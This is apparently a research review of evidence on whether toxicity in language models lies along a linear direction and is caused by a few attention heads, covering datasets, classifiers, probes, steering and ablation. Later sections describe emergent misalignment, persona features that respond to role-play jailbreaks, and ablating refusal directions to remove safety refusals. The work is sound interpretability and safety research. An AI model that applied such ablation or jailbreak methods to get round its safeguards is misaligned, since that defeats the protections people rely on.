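# Linear representations of toxicity in language models and the limits of localising it to a few attention heads

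## Toxic text, the parts of a transformer, and the assumption

Language models learn from web text, some of it abusive, and they sometimes produce abusive text. In this research, toxicity means insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene text, as labelled in a named dataset or scored by a named classifier. Developers have tried to reduce it by training on cleaner text, banning words, and changing the model's activations (the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output) while it generates text.

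Researchers who study activations often assume that toxicity corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that a small number of attention heads, one kind of component in these models, cause toxic output. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes both assumptions explicit. It ranks a model's heads by a causal score, selects the top few (36 in LLaMA-3-8B, 18 in Vicuna-7B and five in Mistral-7B), and pushes their outputs away from a toxic direction. The two assumptions need different evidence, and all of it depends on how people decided which texts were toxic.

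### Labelled text

Many of the labels originated with Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), a joint project of Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, collected human labels of personal attacks in more than 100,000 English Wikipedia comments. Jigsaw then released larger collections through contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The 2018 contest used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and a comment could have more than one of the six labels. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) counts 21,384 comments labelled "toxic", 12,140 "obscene" and 11,304 "insult", but only 689 threats, so a classifier trained on this set learns mostly from rudeness and obscenity.

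The 2019 contest used Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that it has 1.8 million comments labelled for toxicity, 450,000 of which are also labelled for the identities they mention. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, a classifier trained on these comments, up to ten annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic.

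A list of swear words would catch much of the toxicity in these comments but almost none in ToxiGen, where 98.2% of the statements contain no slur or swear word. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign. They prompted GPT-3 with batches of hateful or harmless example sentences about a group, and labelled each new statement according to its prompt. Annotators checked a subset and judged 94.5% of its toxic examples to be hate speech.

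In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) studied implicit hate written by people. They define it as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm or metaphor, that disparages a protected group or person. Their Implicit Hate corpus comes from the Twitter accounts of US hate groups. They removed tweets with explicit keywords, and three crowd workers then labelled each remaining tweet. This gave 4,909 implicitly hateful tweets, 933 explicitly hateful ones and 13,291 that were not hateful. All three workers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets, so models trained on these labels also learn from a fair amount of noise.

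Matched pairs of toxic and neutral sentences are the most convenient data for methods that subtract one activation from another. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers to write neutral versions of toxic sentences from Jigsaw, Reddit and Twitter. Other workers checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and was no longer offensive. The dataset contains 12,610 toxic sentences with 20,437 rewrites.

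However, the procedure narrows what "toxic" means. Workers could decline to edit a sentence if its content, rather than its wording, was toxic, so the dataset tended to lose hateful claims and keep rude phrasing. More than a fifth of the edits to Reddit and Twitter sentences only deleted or replaced a common swear word, compared with about 3% for Jigsaw sentences. A direction computed from these pairs therefore probably represents swearing in part, which a direction computed from ToxiGen could hardly do.

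*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tests the toxicity of text that a model writes. The researchers sampled 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity score, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. At a threshold of 0.5, the set has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. The model continues each prompt 25 times. The researchers report the highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

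For GPT-2 that share was 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on non-toxic ones. If every continuation of a non-toxic prompt had the same independent chance of being toxic, a chance of only 2.6% would be enough to produce the 48% figure. Still, a model can plainly write toxic text without a toxic prompt.

### Automatic scorers

Researchers score continuations with classifiers because nobody can read millions of them. For most of the past decade, the standard classifier was Perspective API, a free Jigsaw service that takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Perspective also scores threats, insults, profanity, identity attacks and severe toxicity separately.

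Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real body of text. They argue that a score of 0.7 therefore doesn't indicate how common, severe or widely recognised the toxicity is.

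Perspective is also weaker on language model output, the text that matters most here. When Gehman and colleagues judged samples themselves, they agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without assigning version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a 2023 rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, in which 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity part of HELM, a widely used benchmark suite. A drop in measured toxicity between two papers may therefore come from a change in Perspective rather than from the method under test.

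The service's last day is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have archived the service's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The archive is a fixed reference for those texts, but it cannot be used to score new model output.

Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is the most widely used open alternative. It consists of three fine-tuned transformer classifiers, one for each Jigsaw contest: "original" for the Wikipedia comments, "unbiased" for Civil Comments, and a multilingual one that covers seven languages. Researchers can download and keep the weights, so the classifier they use can't be retrained without their knowledge. However, Unitary notes that the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face currently give different results from its code library.

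Unitary also warns that a comment containing swearing or insults will probably score as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Wang and colleagues use Detoxify as their main measure. An intervention that only stops a model from swearing looks successful on such a measure, while a politely worded slander of an ethnic group may score low both before and after the intervention.

### Inside a transformer

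A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this the usual way to think about these models. If $x_i^{(\ell)}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out normalisation steps, a layer makes two additions:

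$$\tilde{x}_i^{(\ell)} = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{h} W_O^{(\ell,h)} z_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

$$x_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(\ell)} + \sum_{n} m_n^{(\ell)}\, v_n^{(\ell)}$$

The top line covers the attention heads, the only parts that move information between positions. Head $h$ takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions, $z_i^{(\ell,h)} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W_V^{(\ell,h)} x_j^{(\ell-1)}$, where the weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one and depend on the text. The matrix $W_O^{(\ell,h)}$ maps the result back to the width of the stream.

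The feed-forward layer, also called the MLP, works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number, the activation $m_n$, from the residual stream at that position. The neuron then multiplies a fixed value vector $v_n$ by that number and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Since everything is addition, the component of the final stream along any direction $d$ splits exactly into parts:

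$$d \cdot x_i^{(L)} = d \cdot x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell,h} d \cdot W_O^{(\ell,h)} z_i^{(\ell,h)} + \sum_{\ell,n} m_n^{(\ell)}\, (d \cdot v_n^{(\ell)})$$

Here $x_i^{(0)}$ is the vector for the token itself, before any layer has acted. Given a toxic direction $d$, we can calculate how much each head and each neuron contributes to it directly. This sum does not capture indirect effects, because a head that adds nothing along $d$ may still change the activations of neurons in later layers that write along $d$.

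Researchers mostly use one of two methods to find a toxic direction. The first is to train a linear probe, a classifier that takes an activation $x$ and predicts "toxic" with probability $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. They fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled text, measure the probe's accuracy on held-out text, and use $w$ as the direction. The second method, difference of means, takes the direction to be the average activation on toxic texts minus the average on non-toxic texts.

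The two methods can give different directions. If both classes are Gaussian clouds with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier has $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{toxic}} - \mu_{\text{non-toxic}})$, which points along the difference of means only in special cases, such as when the clouds are round. A probe can give a large weight to a coordinate whose mean differs only slightly between the classes, if that coordinate varies little within each class.

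Steering means adding a vector to the activations, or subtracting one, while the model generates. Wang and colleagues steer individual heads. For each head they average the difference between its outputs on the non-toxic and the toxic member of each pair, which gives a vector $v^{(\ell,h)}$, and during generation they apply

$$z^{(\ell,h)} \leftarrow z^{(\ell,h)} + \alpha\, \sigma^{(\ell,h)}\, v^{(\ell,h)}$$

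where $\sigma^{(\ell,h)}$ is now the standard deviation of the head's activations along that vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A large enough push will wreck the text, toxicity included, so papers report perplexity alongside the toxicity score. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a jump in it signals damage.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many texts. If toxic output falls, the component mattered, at least under that replacement. Activation patching uses a more specific replacement. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as a toxic sentence and its neutral rewrite, and copies one component's activation from one run into the other. The activation can also come from another model, such as a fine-tuned copy. The resulting change in output is the effect of that component's activation, with the input held fixed.

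### Two claims

Head-level detoxification assumes both that the model encodes toxicity as a direction in its activations (the linearity claim) and that a small, named set of heads causes toxic output (the localisation claim). Either claim can be true without the other, as two invented models show.

In a hypothetical model, a thousand components each add a thousandth of the total along a toxic direction, and the model produces abusive text when the total is high. A probe on the residual stream detects toxicity almost perfectly, and subtracting the direction from the stream makes the model's output polite. But ablating any 36 of the components lowers the total by only 3.6%. Toxicity is therefore linearly represented in this model, but the claim that it is localised to a few attention heads fails. That claim would fail just as badly if the whole total came from feed-forward neurons.

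The other model answers insults with insults. One of its heads signals whether the words of a message are kind ($+1$) or harsh ($-1$), and another signals whether the speaker means them ($+1$) or not ($-1$). Sarcastic praise $(+1,-1)$ and sincere abuse $(-1,+1)$ are insults, while sincere praise $(+1,+1)$ and friendly teasing $(-1,-1)$ are harmless. No straight line separates the insults from the harmless messages. If the four cases are equally common, the best linear probe classifies three of the four correctly, and the difference of means is zero because both classes average to the origin.

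Feed-forward neurons in the next layer can still multiply the two signals and trigger a hostile reply, and ablating the two heads stops these replies. Toxicity is therefore localised in this model, but it is not linear at the output of those heads. It may well lie along a direction after the neurons multiply the signals, so whether toxicity is linear in this model depends on the layer.

Experiments on the assumption produce three kinds of finding, which are easy to confuse in papers. Readability means that a probe can recover toxicity labels from activations. Steerability means that moving activations along a direction changes how toxic the output is. Causal concentration means that intervening on a few components removes most of the toxic output, while intervening on the same number of other components does not.

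Readability and steerability are relevant to the linearity claim, but only causal concentration supports the localisation claim. Successfully steering a few heads is not enough to establish causal concentration. Each head adds its output to a stream that all later layers share, so a vector injected through almost any head might have worked.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that toxicity is represented linearly is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that this version of the hypothesis is too vague to test. They start from Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong form, in which a network represents all the features it uses as linear directions, and a weak form,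 in which it represents some of them that way.

A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and the survey lists several, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute because it covers only "some" features, so any feature that fails can be treated as an exception. Neither form helps much with toxicity, because the strong form is already false and the weak form could be true even if toxicity is not represented linearly.

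A third version, from Park and colleagues in 2024, works with counterfactual pairs such as "king" and "queen". It has three conditions: the differences between pairs share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. The same approach could be applied to pairs like those in ParaDetox. Park and colleagues showed that a suitable inner product unifies the three conditions, but their proof covers only the final layer. Lee and colleagues note that most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Steering studies on detoxification follow that pattern, so the proof does not cover the layers where people steer.

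The survey's own proposal is to make each claim about one feature in one setting. Fix a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it, a distribution of texts $\mathcal{D}$, and a feature, which consists of a labelling rule $y_f$, a loss $\ell_f$ that counts errors, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The model has formed a linear representation of the feature if

$$\exists\, W, b: \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_f\left(W\,\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

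where $\mathrm{emb}_M^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at $l$ for text $x$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this just says that some linear probe is wrong at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time.

A testable claim about toxicity would then be, for example, that a linear probe on the residual stream of LLaMA-3-8B, after layer 16 at the last token, recovers the majority toxicity label on Civil Comments with at most 10% error. Changing any of these details makes it a different claim. A positive result on Civil Comments doesn't imply a positive result on ToxiGen, which lacks the swear words. The labelling rule matters as much as the texts. With Perspective scores as labels, Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective changed which feature "toxicity" referred to, so a probe that matched the 2020 labels on RealToxicityPrompts would have disagreed with many of the later ones.

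The choice of tolerance $\varepsilon$ also has to take into account the share of toxic texts in the test set, and a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing that share. With $W = 0$, the probe ignores the activation and always gives the same answer. On RealToxicityPrompts, always answering "non-toxic" is correct for 78% of the prompts, so even a model that doesn't represent toxicity meets any $\varepsilon$ of 0.22 or more. ToxiGen is balanced, so the same probe is wrong half the time there.

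Lee and colleagues separate this question of formation from the question of use. Formation is about whether the text produces an activation from which the feature can be linearly decoded, and use is about whether the rest of the network relies on that feature to produce the output. To test for use, they start with a representation that has passed the formation test, intervene on the activation in a specified way, and check whether the output changes as it should if the feature changed.

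A probe cannot show that a model uses the information the probe detects, because researchers train the probe separately and the model's later layers may be unaffected by the direction it finds. A linear probe can also miss information that is present but that only a nonlinear classifier can recover.

For toxicity, the gap between formation and use is wide because there are two things to represent, whether the text so far is toxic and whether the text to come will be. Most probes learn the first, because their labels describe finished texts. In the human-written sentences behind RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of only $-0.08$ between the toxicity of the first half and that of the second. GPT-2 does write toxic text more often after toxic prompts, but it also turns some innocuous prompts into abuse, and in those cases a direction that detects toxic prompts may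 have nothing to detect.

The survey counts detoxification among its examples of linear representation, based on a 2023 study by Turner and colleagues that steered GPT2-XL, GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA3-8B. This is evidence about whether the models use the representation, and its strength depends on the intervention, which the definition leaves to the researcher. If adding a vector makes the output polite, the later layers respond to that vector. They may not have relied on the same direction when they produced toxic text unprompted, because a strong enough push towards friendly words would lower the toxicity score of almost any output. If removing the direction from ordinary toxic runs eliminates the toxicity without changing perplexity, that is better evidence that the model was using it.

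## Evidence that toxicity lies along one direction

The usual starting point is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (January 2024), in which Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 24 layers and a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide. They looked for toxicity in its activations and weights. They then fine-tuned it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, and examined what had changed.

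### A probe and its nearest words

A linear probe trained on 90% of 561,808 Jigsaw comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, correctly classified 94% of the remaining 10%. Its input for each comment was the last-layer residual stream averaged over all token positions.

The probe's weights form a vector $W$ in the same space as the residual stream, so we can check which tokens it lies closest to. GPT-2 scores each possible next token $w$ by the dot product $e_w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the final residual stream and $e_w$ is a fixed vector for that token. Five of the six tokens the paper lists as closest to $W$ are obscenities, and the sixth is "holes".

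Lee, Bai and colleagues then compared $W$ with the value vectors of the model's 98,304 feed-forward neurons and kept the 128 most similar ones. When a neuron with value vector $v$ has activation $m$, it changes the probability of each token as follows:

$$p(w \mid x + m v) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m\, e_w \cdot v)$$

Since $v$ is fixed, a neuron always promotes the same words when it is active, and the text only determines how strongly. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Other neurons promote words that are contemptuous but not obscene, such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" in layer 12, and "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward" in layer 16. So $W$ covers contempt as well as swearing. It may also combine more than one concept. When the researchers extracted the main directions shared by the 128 vectors, the first was mostly swearing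 and insults, while the next two were mostly sexual vocabulary.

### Why 94% accuracy is weak evidence

The paper doesn't give the share of toxic comments, so it is unclear how far 94% lies above the baseline of always answering "non-toxic".

A probe that clearly beats this baseline may still have learned the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained a probe to predict it. The language model can't have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer did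 about as well on parts of speech (97.3%) but got 92.8% of the random labels right, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. For toxicity, how much high selectivity shows depends on the control. $W$ has only 1,024 weights and was trained on about 505,600 comments, so it could hardly have memorised random labels for whole comments, and almost any real accuracy would look selective by comparison. A harder control would retrain the probe to detect comments containing any of a set of harmless words that are as common as the swear words. If that probe also reached about 94%, the original result would show only that the last layer preserves which words a comment contained. Lee, Bai and colleagues report neither control.

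Control tasks also can't show that the model uses the information a probe detects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this with a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They decomposed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

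Ablating features that appeared on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number of features ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The gap was narrower on held-out statements, 12.2% against 8.5%, so the exact figures shouldn't be relied on much, but the ordering was the same in every run.

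The way researchers fit a probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ordinary least-squares probes with ridge probes, which penalise large weights. The least-squares probes decoded the target variable but failed when the researchers intervened along their directions, even in a toy transformer with exhaustive data. Ridge probes mostly passed when the researchers chose the penalty that worked best under intervention, and activations varied a lot along these probes' directions. The covariance formula for the best linear classifier points to the same weakness in probes without a penalty.

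Results from last-layer probes call for particular caution. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, a probe could read the count from the final-layer object tokens even though those tokens no longer affected the answer. The object tokens did affect the answer in the middle layers, where the probe could barely read the count from them.

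### What subtracting the direction adds

Steering tests whether changing the direction changes the output, which probe accuracy cannot show. Lee, Bai and colleagues took 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that elicit extremely toxic text from language models. They subtracted $\alpha W$ from the last-layer residual stream while GPT-2 continued the prompts, then scored the continuations with Perspective API. They repeated this with two other vectors, and for each of the three they chose $\alpha$ so that perplexity was close to the DPO model's.

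| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Minus the probe vector $W$ | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Minus the main direction of the 128 value vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Minus the value vector of neuron 770, layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting one vector cut the toxicity score by 46%, compared with 54% for DPO, with a similar increase in perplexity. This is a real effect, but it would be more convincing if the table included a random vector scaled to raise perplexity by the same amount.

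The choice of layer limits what the result can mean. Suppose that only the final matrix comes after the subtraction, and leave out normalisation. The score of token $w$ is then

$$e_w \cdot (x - \alpha W) = e_w \cdot x - \alpha\,(e_w \cdot W)$$

The deduction $\alpha\,(e_w \cdot W)$ doesn't depend on $x$, so each token's penalty is the same in every context. The penalty is largest for the tokens closest to $W$, which are mostly obscenities. Steering at the last layer is therefore close to a soft list of banned words. It needn't change anything the model computes about insults or hatred, because hardly any computation is left after that layer.

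The paper's sample continuations fit this reading. When the researchers subtracted neuron 770's vector, the model continued the prompt "Holy" with "Cow!" instead of an expletive. It continued "So I'm starting to think she's full of" with "it", which keeps the insult without the swear word.

Perspective is poor at detecting implicit toxicity. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) prompted GPT-3.5-turbo for replies that were toxic without being explicit, and 96.69% of them got past Perspective. A drop in Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.245 could therefore come almost entirely from the text having fewer swear words. Human ratings of the steered text, or a test on ToxiGen, would help settle this.

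Steering at an earlier layer is a harder test, because the remaining layers have to respond to the change. Results depend on the method and exactly where it is applied. *LinEAS* (2025), a comparison of steering methods on newer models, found that two established linear methods made DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-1.5B slightly more toxic when applied to the outputs of certain normalisation layers. *DAPI* (2025) steers at the last layer but replaces the single vector with a separate probe for each category of toxicity, and subtracts whichever one it selects.

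The swear words near $W$ may also come partly from GPT-2's training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of the language model OLMo-1B on filtered web text with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They probed every layer with Jigsaw data and took the 50 tokens nearest to the most accurate probe. About six of these tokens were toxic for the model trained without 4chan text, and about 11 for the model trained with the most.

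Li and colleagues conclude that the second model represented toxicity better. They also suggest that when toxic text is rare in training, its direction overlaps with those of unrelated features. In a four-layer toy transformer, the direction of a rare feature separated from the others as the researchers added data about it. If the same happens in large models, pushing hard along the toxic direction of a model trained on clean text will also disturb unrelated features. However, most of the nearest tokens were harmless even in the model trained on 4chan, so a list of nearest tokens is a rough guide at best.

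### What DPO left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences for the DPO training. The preferred text in each pair was GPT-2's ordinary continuation. To get the rejected text, they used the probe $W$ to push GPT-2 towards toxic text during generation. Training raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text, both relative to a frozen copy of the original model. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

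After DPO, the toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every set of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The model therefore still contained the neurons that promote abuse, but they were less active. Each neuron also has a key vector $k$, and its activation is $m = \sigma(k \cdot x)$, where $x$ is the residual stream and $\sigma$ is a function that stays near zero for negative inputs. The neuron is active only when $x$ lies in the region where $k \cdot x$ is large enough. DPO had shifted the residual stream by a fairly constant offset, which moved it out of these regions on prompts that used to trigger abuse.

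The offset came from tiny changes to a great many value vectors in earlier feed-forward layers, mostly those of neurons that are inactive on these prompts. GPT-2's inactive neurons output a small negative number instead of zero. Each value vector had therefore moved slightly in the direction opposite to the offset, and multiplying it by the negative activation reversed that change.

A fairly constant offset that lowers toxicity is weaker evidence for a linear account than it looks, because the researchers had used $W$ to write the rejected texts. The training therefore penalised text along $W$ by design, and it would be surprising if the model had not moved away from the neurons closest to $W$. The finding also offers little support for localisation to attention heads. On 295 prompts that GPT-2 completes with one particular swear word, the layers that most raised that word's probability were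 all feed-forward layers. Later work has extended the probe to four newer models and revised this account of DPO.

### The toxic persona feature

In June 2025 OpenAI reported a direction in the middle layer of a much larger model, GPT-4o, that can be used to steer it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations and used 44 test prompts to measure which features became more active after the bad fine-tuning. They tested the 1,000 features whose activity increased most by steering the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

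The strongest of these features is called the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers, with at most 10% of responses incoherent. Its change in activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. These interventions are much better evidence of steerability than last-layer steering of GPT-2, because half the network still has to process the change.

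In web text, however, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and its peaks often don't fall on the most offensive words, so it isn't a detector of offensive words. In chats, it responds to passages that users have flagged as offensive and to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It responds most to jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. It distinguished these from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93 and from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The words listed as nearest to its direction concern killing and assault and include no obscenities.

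The experiment measured malicious intent, so its results can't simply be carried over to toxicity scores. Jigsaw labels toxicity as a property of a piece of text, whereas a persona is a kind of speaker. A comically evil character may swear, but it may also recommend a crime politely. When asked for one wish, the steered GPT-4o answered "unlimited control over the lives of all people", which contains no rude words. Most classifiers would also label text toxic when someone swears at a slow computer without malice. Toxicity and malice do overlap, and the study's grader counted explicitly racist and sexist statements as misaligned.

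The persona isn't a single direction either. The other nine features could also steer misalignment, and several represent kinds of sarcasm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with one feature of Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning runs did. But three features of Gemma 2 9B each produced a different kind of misconduct on the same prompt: megalomania, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation.

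Vetter and colleagues also included the control missing from the GPT-2 study. They steered three of the models with 50 random features from among those that fine-tuning had changed most. The average misalignment rate was at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features they selected by meaning. So the effect depends on the direction in which the model is pushed.

### A failed search on ToxiGen

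Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, report a negative result in an appendix. Their main subject is truth in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models. They test a direction by directional ablation, which removes the component along a unit vector $\hat r$ from the residual stream at every layer and position:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

Removing a single direction switched the answers for at least 98.6% of simple factual statements in all five models, with little effect on unrelated instructions.

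They then tried to find a toxicity direction with ToxiGen, whose hateful statements contain almost no swear words, and tested two candidates. The first was the difference between the activations of a model that writes toxic text and one that doesn't, and ablating it made the output unintelligible. The second was the ordinary difference of means between toxic and benign statements. Ablating it removed explicit refusals such as "I cannot respond", but the model still didn't write toxic text when asked. They concluded that they had no valid linear direction for toxicity, so they couldn't search for the multi-dimensional representations they were interested in.

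The appendix covers this in one paragraph, without numbers, so it is weak evidence that no such direction exists. A different layer or better contrasts might have worked. But the method had just succeeded on truth, and ToxiGen lacks the swear words that probably account for much of the GPT-2 result. How the difference of means failed is also informative, because the direction it found affected refusal.

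### Why toxicity and refusal get mixed up

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. When a researcher feeds such a model toxic and benign texts, the two groups differ in toxicity and also in what the model is about to do. Suppose that toxic text adds a vector $\tau$ to the activation, and that an upcoming refusal adds a vector $\rho$. If the model refuses a fraction $p_T$ of the toxic texts and $p_B$ of the benign ones, the difference of means is

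$$\mu_{\text{toxic}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} = \tau + (p_T - p_B)\,\rho$$

At refusal rates of 90% and 10%, the "toxic direction" contains $0.8\rho$. GPT-2 was not trained to refuse, so both rates are about zero and the $\rho$ term disappears. Researchers find the refusal direction in nearly the same way as the toxic direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) subtracts the average last-token activation on 450 harmless prompts from the average on 450 harmful ones.

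Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness and refusal can be separated in versions of Llama and Qwen. They sorted instructions by whether each was harmful and whether the model refused it. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by harmfulness, even for harmful instructions that the model accepted. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse. A difference of means at that position therefore mostly captures refusal.

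A steering test supported the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues followed harmless instructions with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", even though the same push makes the model refuse harmless requests.

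The angle between the two directions depends on the model and the layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of only 0.16 in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late layers. This is inconvenient because researchers usually steer in the middle layers.

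Refusal may not be a single direction either, which could explain why the ToxiGen ablation only partly worked. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, and steering with different ones changes the style of refusal. Ablating the direction derived from safety prompts nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of some other kinds of requests, such as incomplete or unsupported ones. Yu and colleagues may likewise have removed a blunt form of refusal and left a gentler one.

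A researcher could apply the four-group design to toxicity by comparing toxic with benign texts separately among the texts the model refuses and the texts it answers. Within each group $p_T = p_B$, so the refusal term cancels and only $\tau$ remains.

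## Subspaces and nonlinear codes for toxicity

Even without the refusal term, a difference of means is a single vector, and a model's representation of toxicity may be more complicated. The model could use several directions, such as one for swearing and another for sexual insults, or a subspace, which contains every combination of a few directions. It could place texts on a curved set, where the direction from harmless to toxic changes from point to point. Toxicity could also depend on the product of two features, so that neither feature predicts it alone. Subtracting one fixed vector works less well in each of these cases than in the one before it.

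### Several features in a sparse autoencoder

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for toxic features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the residual stream. They fed in a string of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms, listed the most active features, and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand. This left three to eight toxic features per layer.

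They then tried ablating the features, and steering away from one of them at every token, whether or not it was active. They scored continuations of 1,199 RealToxicityPrompts prompts with Detoxify. Ablation lowered the average score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Steering at full strength lowered Gemma's score to 0.11 with little loss of fluency in most settings. It lowered GPT-2's score to close to zero, but nearly all of GPT-2's output was then incoherent.

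Ablation is the better test of what the model was using, and it had a modest effect. The remaining toxicity may come from features that the search missed, or from the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct.

The number of toxic features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. When Goyal and colleagues replaced Gemma's dictionary of 16,000 features with one of 65,000, the toxic features split into narrower ones. Steering with the best single feature then left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than with the smaller dictionary, but steering with the sum of the layer's toxic features reduced that gap to 0.01. Together, the narrow features seem to have roughly the same effect as one broad feature in the smaller dictionary, so their number is weak evidence of how many directions the model itself uses.

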